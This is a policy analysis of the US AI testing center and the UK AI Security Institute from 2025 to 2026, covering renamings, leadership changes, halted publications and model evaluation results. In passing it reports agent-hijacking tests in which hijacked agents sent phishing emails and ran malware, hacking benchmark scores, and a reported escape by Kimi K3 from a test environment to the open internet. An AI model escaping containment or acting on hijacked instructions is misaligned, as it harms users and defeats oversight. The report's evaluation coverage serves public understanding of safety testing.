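Hartford's facts were correct, but the center had not reported finding any of those things. Its hijacking test concerned criminals who might take over a user's agent. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware, which is a danger to the user even if the Chinese government has no part in it. The confusion came largely from the presentation, because someone who heard a cabinet secretary call foreign AI dangerous could easily assume that testers had caught it spying.

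The security results agree with what others found. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on R1, which refused none. DeepSeek's researchers, writing in *Nature* two weeks before the center's report, rated R1's built-in safety as moderate and said that a separate risk-control system raised it. The center tested the weights without that system. Many companies run open models this way, so its 94% figure is useful, but it overstates the risk for people who use a well-filtered service.

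The finding on censorship was also no surprise, since the American company Perplexity had retrained R1 in February 2025 to remove the censorship. The test was one-sided, however, because staff asked about Beijing's misleading accounts and had no matching questions about Washington's. The result is good evidence that DeepSeek's models repeat party claims, but it doesn't show whether American models favor their own government.

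The cost comparison held up least well. On September 29, the day before the report came out, DeepSeek released a new model and cut its prices by more than half. If its best model had cost half as much in the center's calculation and performed the same, the result would have reversed, with DeepSeek cheaper than GPT-5-mini. The center could hardly have rerun its tests overnight, but prices that can change so quickly were weak support for a press release about lasting American superiority.

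So the measurements were mostly sound, but the political framing went further than they supported. The center continued this work in 2026. NIST lists an April evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the center later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. The title of that study, "CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2", states no conclusion about the model.

### New testers under the old name

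The most important change to the center's position in 2026 came from an order that left its name unchanged. Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It created a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack and assigned the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The NSA's director decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

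The Commerce Department has only a consulting role in this process, through the director of NIST, and the order does not mention the center. The order took away none of the center's assigned tasks, since Lutnick had given it only unclassified evaluations. But cybersecurity is first on the center's list of risks, and early access to models is its scarcest resource. Developers can now also take unreleased models to agencies that have far more money and their own classified information to test against.

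A good argument for using the NSA is that it knows more about hacking than a measurement agency does. The disadvantage for credibility is that outsiders cannot read classified results or compare them with the center's or anyone else's.

### From "AI" to "SI"

Trump proposed the term "super intelligence" at the United Nations in September 2026, saying that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super", and that the order that followed cites no other consultation. Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on September 29. Stanciuc also found the signatures of six technology leaders on the pages of the order that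 were posted online. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, whose companies had been the first to let the center test their models.

Agencies must use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but old contracts, grants and regulations keep their wording. Trump's stated reason for the change is that today's systems do far more than imitate human intelligence. But according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), he gave "Super Intelligence" the same definition that existing law gives artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That definition covers a spam filter as well as GPT-6.2 Astra. Kratsios, the science adviser, had 60 days, until November 28, to draft a proper definition for Congress.

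NIST had retitled its main topic page on AI, now NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), by the afternoon of September 30. The White House took longer to change its own site, AI.gov, which still used "AI" 45 times on October 2 but had dropped it by October 29, according to *The government stops saying AI* (2026) from Inside the Suits, a website that tracks such changes. The center was renamed within the same few weeks. By October 28, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) was calling it the "recently renamed" Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Officials also moved "innovation" ahead of "standards" in the name, with no visible effect on the center's work.

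NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as Lutnick's statement, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable edit replaced two references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory with "NIST staff", and NIST may have made it before the renaming. The page still advertises "AI evaluations" and a CAISI report.

The name changes had little effect on some of the center's safety research. For example, in February 2025, when the center was still the AI Safety Institute, it agreed to develop tests with the company Scale AI, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. Twenty months later, after two name changes, the partners released DualChem, a set of 600 expert-written questions about chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses, FedScoop reported. Scale tested about 30 leading models. They answered roughly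 half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The researchers were more surprised that models usually answered questions even after identifying them as potentially dangerous.

The new vocabulary creates a practical problem for people who write technical reports. Researchers and AI companies generally use "superintelligence" for systems that outperform the best human minds in nearly every field. Whether and when such systems will arrive is one of the most important questions the center could help answer. Its staff must now use almost the same word for every AI system, including weak ones, and would need a new term for the stronger meaning. Jason Blazakis argued in Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) that the term also draws the government into a dispute between people who expect such systems to bring abundance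 and those who expect disaster.

The old term remains in use elsewhere. The State Department extended "super intelligence" to job titles but left legal language unchanged, as DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near superintelligence in the usual sense. If Lieu is right, a future law on the center's work would use "SI" in a different sense from the center's own reports.

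## Who controls the US center's leaders and its publications?

The US center formally answers to the director of NIST and, through NIST, to the commerce secretary. But in April 2026 White House officials reportedly forced out its new director after four days, and in June they reportedly told its staff to stop publishing reports on the models they tested. The center has since released evaluations of Chinese models, but none devoted to an American one.

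### The directors

Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser in Biden's White House, became the institute's first director in February 2024. She left in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump took office, and later joined Anthropic. Lutnick named no successor when he announced the center's new name that June, and it is unclear who formally ran the center until April 2026.

| Period | Head | Background | How it ended |
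|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly | Economic adviser to Biden | Left soon after the change of president |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | Unclear | | |
| April 20 to 23, 2026 | Collin Burns | Researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic | Lost the post after four days |
| April to July 2026 | Chris Fall | Senior Energy Department official in Trump's first term | Resigned |
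| Since July 2026 | Arvind Raman (acting) | Director of NIST, former engineering dean at Purdue University | No permanent successor by early December 2026 |

No law establishes the center, so none gives its director a fixed term or limits the grounds for dismissal. The Senate does not vote on the director's appointment, although it did confirm the center's acting head as director of NIST.

### Collin Burns's four days

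Burns had strong technical credentials. As a student, he helped write MMLU, a set of exam questions that became one of the most widely used tests of language models. At OpenAI, he studied whether people can supervise models more capable than themselves, a central problem in AI safety.

Burns started work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to *The Washington Post*, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The newspaper's anonymous sources said officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic. MeriTalk, summarizing the same reporting, wrote that the White House acted once it realized he had worked there.

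The Commerce Department's account did not mention the White House or Anthropic. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department had chosen Fall while Burns was still completing his onboarding. In this version, Burns was still a candidate when the department replaced him. The article had at first said that he would leave the center, and a note at the end records the change.

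The accounts differ on who made the decision and on whether Burns had really taken up the post. The department gave no reason, so the *Post*'s explanation is the only one available. It is plausible, because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". However, the explanation comes from anonymous sources.

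Keeping a recent Anthropic employee out of the job is defensible, whatever the officials' real motive. The center's director oversees tests of models from Anthropic and its competitors. Google might reasonably have hesitated to give an unreleased model to someone who had just left a rival, and a mild report on an Anthropic model would have invited suspicion.

Federal ethics rules already address this problem. For a year after leaving a company, an official normally has to stay out of specific matters that involve it, unless an ethics officer gives permission. Officials also may not work on matters that affect companies in which they own shares. Burns could have sold any shares and let a deputy handle Anthropic. In April 2026, however, that would have kept Burns out of some of the center's most urgent work, because the model that most worried the government was Anthropic's Mythos Preview.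 Anthropic had released it to only about 40 organizations because of its hacking ability.

But a conflict of interest was probably not the White House's motive. A month earlier, Trump had named the sitting chief executives of Nvidia and Meta to PCAST. Council members have less power over test results than the center's director does, but those executives had current financial interests in AI, while Burns's tie was to a former employer. The National Security Agency was also reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos at the time, despite the government's quarrel with the company.

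The difference between a conflict-of-interest rule and a political objection to one company matters for recruitment, because most people who know how to test the strongest models have worked at one of a few companies. Under a conflict-of-interest rule, they know in advance what they must give up to join the government. A political objection is harder to plan for, since a researcher at OpenAI or Google cannot know which company the White House will be fighting next year.

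### Chris Fall and the vacancy

Fall was a more conventional choice. According to NDTV, he had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and earlier worked at the Office of Naval Research. He knew how to run government research but did not come from an AI laboratory. In April a department spokesman described him as a scientist who could keep the United States ahead of other countries in testing advanced models.

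Fall resigned three months later. The department confirmed his resignation on July 20, and an official then said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The April announcement, as Mitchell quoted it, had called Fall "the next Director" and not mentioned a temporary term. The official may have been describing a private understanding or making an awkward departure look planned.

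Raman had been NIST's director for less than three weeks when he also became the center's acting head. The department said it expected to announce a permanent director in the coming weeks, but by early December, more than four months later, there was no sign that it had. Staff carry out the testing, so it can continue without a permanent director. But Raman also has to run the rest of NIST and defend its budget, so he may be reluctant to challenge the White House over one small unit.

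### The deleted page on testing agreements

On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Microsoft, Google and xAI had agreed to submit new models to the center before release. Staff would check the models for weaknesses to cyberattack, possible military misuse and other dangers to national security. Later that month, the department removed the page announcing the agreements. Visitors first saw an error message and were then redirected to the center's general website, which did not contain the details, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

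Neither the department nor the White House explained the deletion when Reuters asked, and the three companies did not comment. The Next Web noted that the program may well be continuing. It also reported that several federal officials had warned that foreign spies might target unreleased models held by the government, a possible reason for second thoughts.

Deleting a web page about a voluntary agreement weakens the agreement without cancelling it. If one of the companies quietly stopped submitting models, the main consequence would be the embarrassment of breaking a public promise, and there is less embarrassment when outsiders can no longer read what the company promised.

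### The June order and the instruction to stop publishing

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2 assigned classified testing of models' hacking abilities to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been warning colleagues about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, which may explain the Treasury's role. An earlier draft would reportedly have given the government 90 days to examine a model before its wider release, but the final order allows 30.

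The order also lets the NSA's director decide when it is appropriate to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers, so an intelligence agency controls disclosure for this part of the government's testing from the start.

On June 9 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized the story. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, a lawyer and former Republican Party official who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House as national cyber director. The officials reportedly wanted the pause because they were concerned that people could use advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The center was to keep testing models and sharing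 the results inside the government.

A dispute over responsibilities may also have been a factor. Some officials told the *Journal* that the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. Asked about the instruction, a White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

### What the center published afterward

The halt either ended for some kinds of report or never covered them. The center's last model evaluation before June was of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) judged to be about eight months behind the leading models. The next was a 21-page report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download. It came out on July 17, five weeks after the *Journal*'s story.

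CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a careful report. Staff concluded that the model was probably the most capable of its kind when it came out, and roughly equal overall to an OpenAI model released six months earlier. On the mathematics tests they used a prompt recommended by Z.ai, without which scores were 5–10% lower. They also reproduced some of the company's own results to check that they had set the model up correctly. In the safety tests, none of the publicly known attacks they tried hijacked an agent running on GLM-5.2. But the model never refused to help build working attacks on software, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

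The report includes American models for comparison. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The table shows the percentage of possible steps each model completed and its success rate on a second set of hacking challenges.

| Model | ExploitBench | Hacking challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 57% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 41% | 71% |
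| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 38% | 48% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 21% | 39% |

These results suggest that the center was still publishing research on American AI. Officials allowed it to publish hacking scores for Mythos, one of the models that prompted the reported instruction. The staff had also tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, in configurations unavailable to the public. That suggests Anthropic and OpenAI were still cooperating after the department deleted its page on testing agreements, which had not covered either company.

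The US center produced the second report with the UK institute. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to make its weights available by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, before the planned release of the weights. The assessment covers two main experiments.

In the first, they gave Kimi K3 the 41 software flaws in ExploitBench, all from the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. It scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2, but never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models did so on about 20 of the flaws.

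The second experiment used a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models had succeeded six and seven times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

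The testers acknowledged the limits of these experiments. The network had a deliberate entry point and no defenders, and they could run only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark. Even so, the assessment was timely and specific. Joint publication also offers some protection, because American officials who wanted to soften a finding would have had to persuade the British as well.

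NIST's list of the center's releases also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and a document on how AI developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing. The November draft on evaluation methods is open for comment until February 22, 2027. The Associated Press's statement in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research" was therefore too broad.

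The list includes no separate evaluation of an American model after June, but this gap began before the halt. The center's last such reports were the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. After it was renamed and before June, it published evaluations of Chinese models and used American ones for comparison. The June instruction may have prevented a change in that pattern.

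The gap gives readers a one-sided view. In the comparisons, American models are more capable and their safeguards generally hold up better. A report devoted to one of them would cover how its safeguards fail and whether its developer fixed the problems before release. The British institute has continued to publish this kind of work on American models.

### How much secrecy does security require?

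Some of what the center learns could help an attacker. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's refusals would be useful to criminals, and a foreign intelligence service might want to know which unreleased model is most worth stealing. Companies may also share more with testers who keep their findings confidential. These are good reasons to withhold methods, and sometimes to delay a report until a developer has fixed a flaw.

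Delaying disclosure until a flaw is fixed has worked before. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that the center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. An attacker could have combined them with other techniques to take over the systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day, and the public learned of them afterward.

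Security is a weaker reason for withholding overall scores. The UK institute's December report on GPT-6.2 Astra gave the model's success rate against a well-protected network without giving attackers instructions. The center likewise published scores for Mythos in July, in a report about a Chinese model. It is hard to see why a report about Mythos could not have safely included the same scores.

The pattern of publication is consistent with either a security motive or a political one. Anyone can already download GLM-5.2 and probe it, so a report on its weaknesses gives attackers little that they could not find themselves. But such a report also embarrasses only a foreign competitor, and an administration that wants American AI to dominate would have political reasons to make the same choice. The text of the instruction would help establish the motive, but the officials who gave it have not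 published it.

Neither explanation accounts well for the lack of a section on censorship or Communist Party narratives in the GLM-5.2 report. Both topics had been prominent in the 2025 DeepSeek study. The Kimi K3 assessment covers only hacking. Publishing results on censorship and party narratives would have endangered nobody and suited the administration's criticism of Chinese AI. The center may have lacked the staff to run the tests, or officials may have wanted to avoid irritating Beijing, but both are guesses.

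### Two letters and a lawsuit

On June 26 Senator Ted Budd (2026) of North Carolina, a Republican like the president, made the first public objection from Congress in a letter to Cairncross and to Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He accepted that the NSA should have a role in testing, but asked them to let the center work alongside the agency and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help outside researchers and American companies, and that the center's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. Budd sent only a copy to Lutnick, whose department includes the center, so he evidently thought the decision lay with the White House.

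Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to Lutnick on August 13. He asked what justified the White House's ousting of Burns and Fall, the removal of the page on testing agreements, and the blocking of the center's reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna's question assumed that Fall had been forced out, but the department had described Fall's departure as a resignation.

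Khanna mainly complained that the center had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump had asked for them in his AI Action Plan. He also cited reports that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment in August and reached the open internet. He argued that the country needed a permanent director for the center while Chinese models were improving so quickly. He asked for answers by September 1.

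Both men argued largely from competition with China, which is effective for winning support from both parties but less useful for getting information about American models. The administration could meet much of Khanna's request by restoring one section to the reports on Chinese AI.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over abuses of government power, sued federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone a right to request government records, subject to exemptions. It wanted documents on the framework for testing advanced models that the administration had drawn up after the June order. The headline of Hale (2026), *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, mentions a fear that secrecy could hide manipulation of AI systems and corruption. That fear is not evidence that officials have done either, but secret rules make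 it hard to check.

The two sides reached an agreement in September. But in early November, Cairncross's office wrote to the nonprofit declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell what the government tests for or what happens when a model does badly.

### Reporting to the White House

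Lutnick himself made more White House control possible when he invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center in about April 2026, around the time Burns lost the job. The invitation became public in October, when The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The report did not identify the three officials.

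On November 8, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement of informal reporting to a White House office. Its two sources, both former government officials, spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. This arrangement could be a weaker form of the October plan or a step toward it. Either way, Raman's formal authority over the center would no longer show who was giving its staff instructions.

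An informal line of authority is a particular problem for credibility because it leaves few records. If a White House official formally orders a change to a report, there may be a document that Congress or a court can demand. If the official only suggests the change in conversation, staff may make it themselves without anyone outside knowing. Cairncross's role makes this concern more concrete because he would supervise staff whose reports he had already helped to halt.

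Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told the AP she hoped "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" would make policy on such powerful technology. The AP compared the center with the US road safety agency, whose staff crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards. The comparison is useful but overstates the center's power, because the center could not set binding standards even with a permanent director and complete freedom to publish.

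The argument for the new arrangement is that independence does little good if nobody consults the center. NDTV observed in July that the center had played little part in some of the administration's biggest AI decisions. Leaders who work beside Kratsios and Cairncross could warn them about a dangerous model within hours. They could also ask for more money, which the center needs. Its $10 million a year has to pay for specialists whom AI companies are also trying to hire and for the computing power to test the largest models.

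So far there is little evidence that closeness has brought these benefits. Lutnick made his invitation about two months before the June order, which still gave the new testing work to other agencies. When the AP described the reporting line in November, the center's budget was still $10 million. Congress would have to approve any large increase. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in the House, has called for a law making the center a permanent part of NIST. That would give it a claim on funding that does not depend on a patron in the White House.

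## Did the UK institute lose anything when "safety" became "security"?

The UK institute lost a public promise to study bias in AI, but very little of its technical work. Since ministers changed its name in February 2025, it has kept testing American models and publishing on subjects well outside national security. AI companies also credit it with finding more flaws than the US center. Its main weakness, which predates the new name, is that no law protects it, so a prime minister can move or reshape it by announcement.

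### Four names in two years

| Date | Name | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | £100 million to build British capability and encourage safe use |
| September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | Focus on risks from the most advanced models |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | A lasting body in place of a taskforce |
| February 2025 | AI Security Institute | New team on crime; bias and freedom of speech ruled out |
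| July 2026 | AI Security Institute | Move to the Cabinet Office |

When Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced the first taskforce, it wanted Britain to build and adopt foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots) and to make them safe. Within five months the taskforce was working mainly on their dangers. This change of purpose was bigger than the one in 2025, and it happened before the body had "safety" in its name.

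Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, chose Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's first chair in June 2023, and he reported to both of them. Hogarth was an entrepreneur and investor who had recently argued in the *Financial Times* for slowing the race toward "God-like AI". No law set qualifications for the job, and Parliament had no vote on the appointment.

Hogarth had invested in many AI start-ups, including Anthropic, whose models the taskforce would want to examine. The government said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. He remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, so he still stood to gain if the technology industry did well. But the sale dealt with the most direct conflict, and ministers got a chair who knew the field. Three years later, American officials reportedly removed Collin Burns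 because of his past at Anthropic.

The department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI when Hogarth arrived. By May 2024 the technical team had more than 30, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, and the institute had released its Inspect software and announced an office in San Francisco.

### What the minister said would change

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that succeeded Sunak's, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. Three days earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told an AI summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* noted that Britain then joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's agreement. Kyle may have wanted to please Washington,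 but he never gave that as a reason for the name change.

Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter of February 24 to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He told her that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers let people download them.

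Kyle wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech" because other parts of his department handled them. He named a grant program called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning services that check whether AI systems are trustworthy.

Kyle kept the subject of risks from the models themselves, which a narrow reading of "security" might have excluded. He wrote that such risks might exist alongside those from people who misuse the models, and that the country must not ignore this possibility. The US center's 2025 tasks include nothing equivalent.

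Kyle's explanations were not quite consistent. The letter presented the exclusion of bias as part of a change, but in the government's written statement to Parliament the same day, he said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on".

### Three different complaints

Some critics objected to the loss of work on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. He told The Independent it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He argued that security and transparency support each other, and that if government stopped asking what data companies train on, the largest internet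 platforms would decide for everyone.

The department replied that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a 'downgrade' of ethics standards*. That statement is hard to reconcile with Sunak's promise in 2023 that the institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. But it is a fair description of the institute's testing, since its joint tests with the Americans in 2024 left out discrimination.

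Ayesha Bhatti criticized the rebranding from the opposite side but agreed with the department about the facts. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors faster adoption of AI, she said the rebranding "achieves little" because the institute had always worked mainly on extreme risks. She would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" that helped people use the technology.

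Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, raised a separate concern about the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, without mentioning bias or free speech. She warned that superficial tests carried out in the name of security could clear AI systems for military use before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry. On the day of the renaming, the government had also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services.

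### What the institute has studied since

| Subject | Before February 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tested | Tested |
| Hacking | Tested | Tested, on harder simulated networks |
| Loss of human control | Included | Included |
| Crime | No separate team | Team with the Home Office |
| Political persuasion | Part of its work on society | Large study published in *Science* |
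| Bias | Promised by Sunak, little testing | Ruled out |

The persuasion study is the best evidence that the institute still studies more than weapons and crime. The AI Security Institute features it on its home page. Researchers had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 AI models about more than 700 political issues and measured how far each conversation moved their opinions. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Misinformation was one of the social harms on Sunak's list, so the institute kept part of his promise under its new name.

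The institute also followed Kyle's instruction to test models from everywhere. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both Chinese, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The US center had judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, but across a wider range of abilities. The two governments' estimates are broadly similar, though the British one implies a slightly smaller lead for American companies.

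Funding and staffing don't suggest a decline either. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the UK institute's 2026 funding at almost six times the US center's, which implies somewhat under $90 million a year. The £100 million from 2023 was start-up money, not an annual budget, so comparing the two can't show whether funding rose or fell. The institute had about 100 staff in total in 2026. The 2024 figure counted only researchers, but the institute has plainly not shrunk.

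Khlaaf's concern about industry partnerships still applies. The institute has expanded its research agreement with Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose models it tests. Staff gain knowledge through such agreements that they could not get elsewhere, so the institute has something to lose if it publishes a harsh report.

### Flaws credited to the British and the Americans

Finding flaws that a developer missed and then had to fix is a good sign of a tester's skill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites the department's annual report as evidence that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

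AI companies sometimes use their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and tests, to credit the people who found such flaws. Transformer compared the credits in two system cards from 2026. An OpenAI announcement from September 2025 allows a third comparison.

| Company document | Credited to the UK institute | Credited to the US center |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announcement, September 2025 | More than a dozen reports of weaknesses in safeguards against biological misuse | Two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent |
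| OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 | Multiple vulnerabilities | None |
| Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable | Multiple vulnerabilities | None |

The British lead is clear, but three documents are a small sample, and companies decide what to put in them. The US center may have reported flaws that nobody made public. The UK institute also has more than three times the staff, according to Transformer, so it ought to find more.

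A shortage of money and staff is the simplest explanation for the American zeros. Lack of skill is an unlikely one. Transformer described the center's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* said the center had "consistently produced rigorous model evaluations" despite a budget that the paper put at a tenth of the British one. The White House's halt to the center's reports does not explain the zeros well either, because a company can still credit a tester who is not allowed to publish. Upheaval in the center's leadership may have contributed, but the cards cannot show how much.

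### Does it still publish unwelcome findings?

The institute's December 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra was bad publicity for OpenAI. Both models had broken into the Zero Energy test network in every run they completed, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The testers also disclosed that their own setup error had given the models more access at the start than intended, a detail they could have left out if they had wanted only a dramatic headline.

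OpenAI had already given both models its highest risk rating for hacking, "Critical", and the report's results supported that rating, so the report was less unwelcome than it might have been. Still, the institute published a detailed report on two leading American models while the US center was publishing none.

It is harder to tell whether the institute would publish findings that embarrassed British ministers. Its earlier report on testing leading systems doesn't settle this, because ministers have no reason to suppress findings they are happy to quote. After its release, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the work put "evidence, not speculation" at the heart of the debate, according to Computer Weekly.

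The closest thing to a test came in November 2026, when the institute's directors warned the prime minister that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. They also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

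Andy Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the day after it was written and published it that afternoon. A transcript appears in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The letter shows that the institute still works on loss of control, 21 months after it became a "security" body. It is weaker evidence that the institute is independent, because Burnham wanted to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and the warning helped him. But the warning also helped people who want a British AI law, which his ministers were resisting.

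### A directorate without a law

The institute is part of a ministry and has no separate legal existence. Its staff have some protection as civil servants. A 2010 law requires the government to recruit them on merit, and ministers do not normally hire or fire them, so a minister could not easily repeat what happened to Burns. But civil servants must carry out ministers' decisions, and they have no right to publish without permission.

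Little stands in the way of a reorganization, as Burnham showed on July 22, 2026, when he abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. This explains why official websites have disagreed about the institute's parent department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) also gives that ministry the lead on AI adoption across the civil service. It is now responsible both for spreading AI through government and for the staff who look for AI's dangers. If those staff found a serious flaw in a model that thousands of officials were using, their own ministry would have to deal with the disruption.

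Labour had promised to make the institute more independent of ministers. In November 2024 Kyle said a planned bill would make companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants the institute to become a regulator, says the government also promised to make it a statutory body in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of recommendations published in January 2025.

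No such law had followed by early December 2026. In the fall Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the infrastructure to build it and copyright law made training the models illegal. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said Narayan was overstating the law, since copyright owners can sue a developer but cannot forbid training in general.

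Without a law, the institute depends on companies' goodwill and, since September 2026, on Washington's too. That month the White House reportedly asked leading AI companies to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The new name did not prevent this interruption, though Kyle may have hoped that a name Washington liked better would protect the institute's access.

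The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has used this dependence to argue against legislation. He told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, as reported in Constantin (2026), *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. The risk is real if the law places demands on American companies, but much smaller if it only fixes the institute's purpose and gives it a right to publish, because that would require nothing of the companies.

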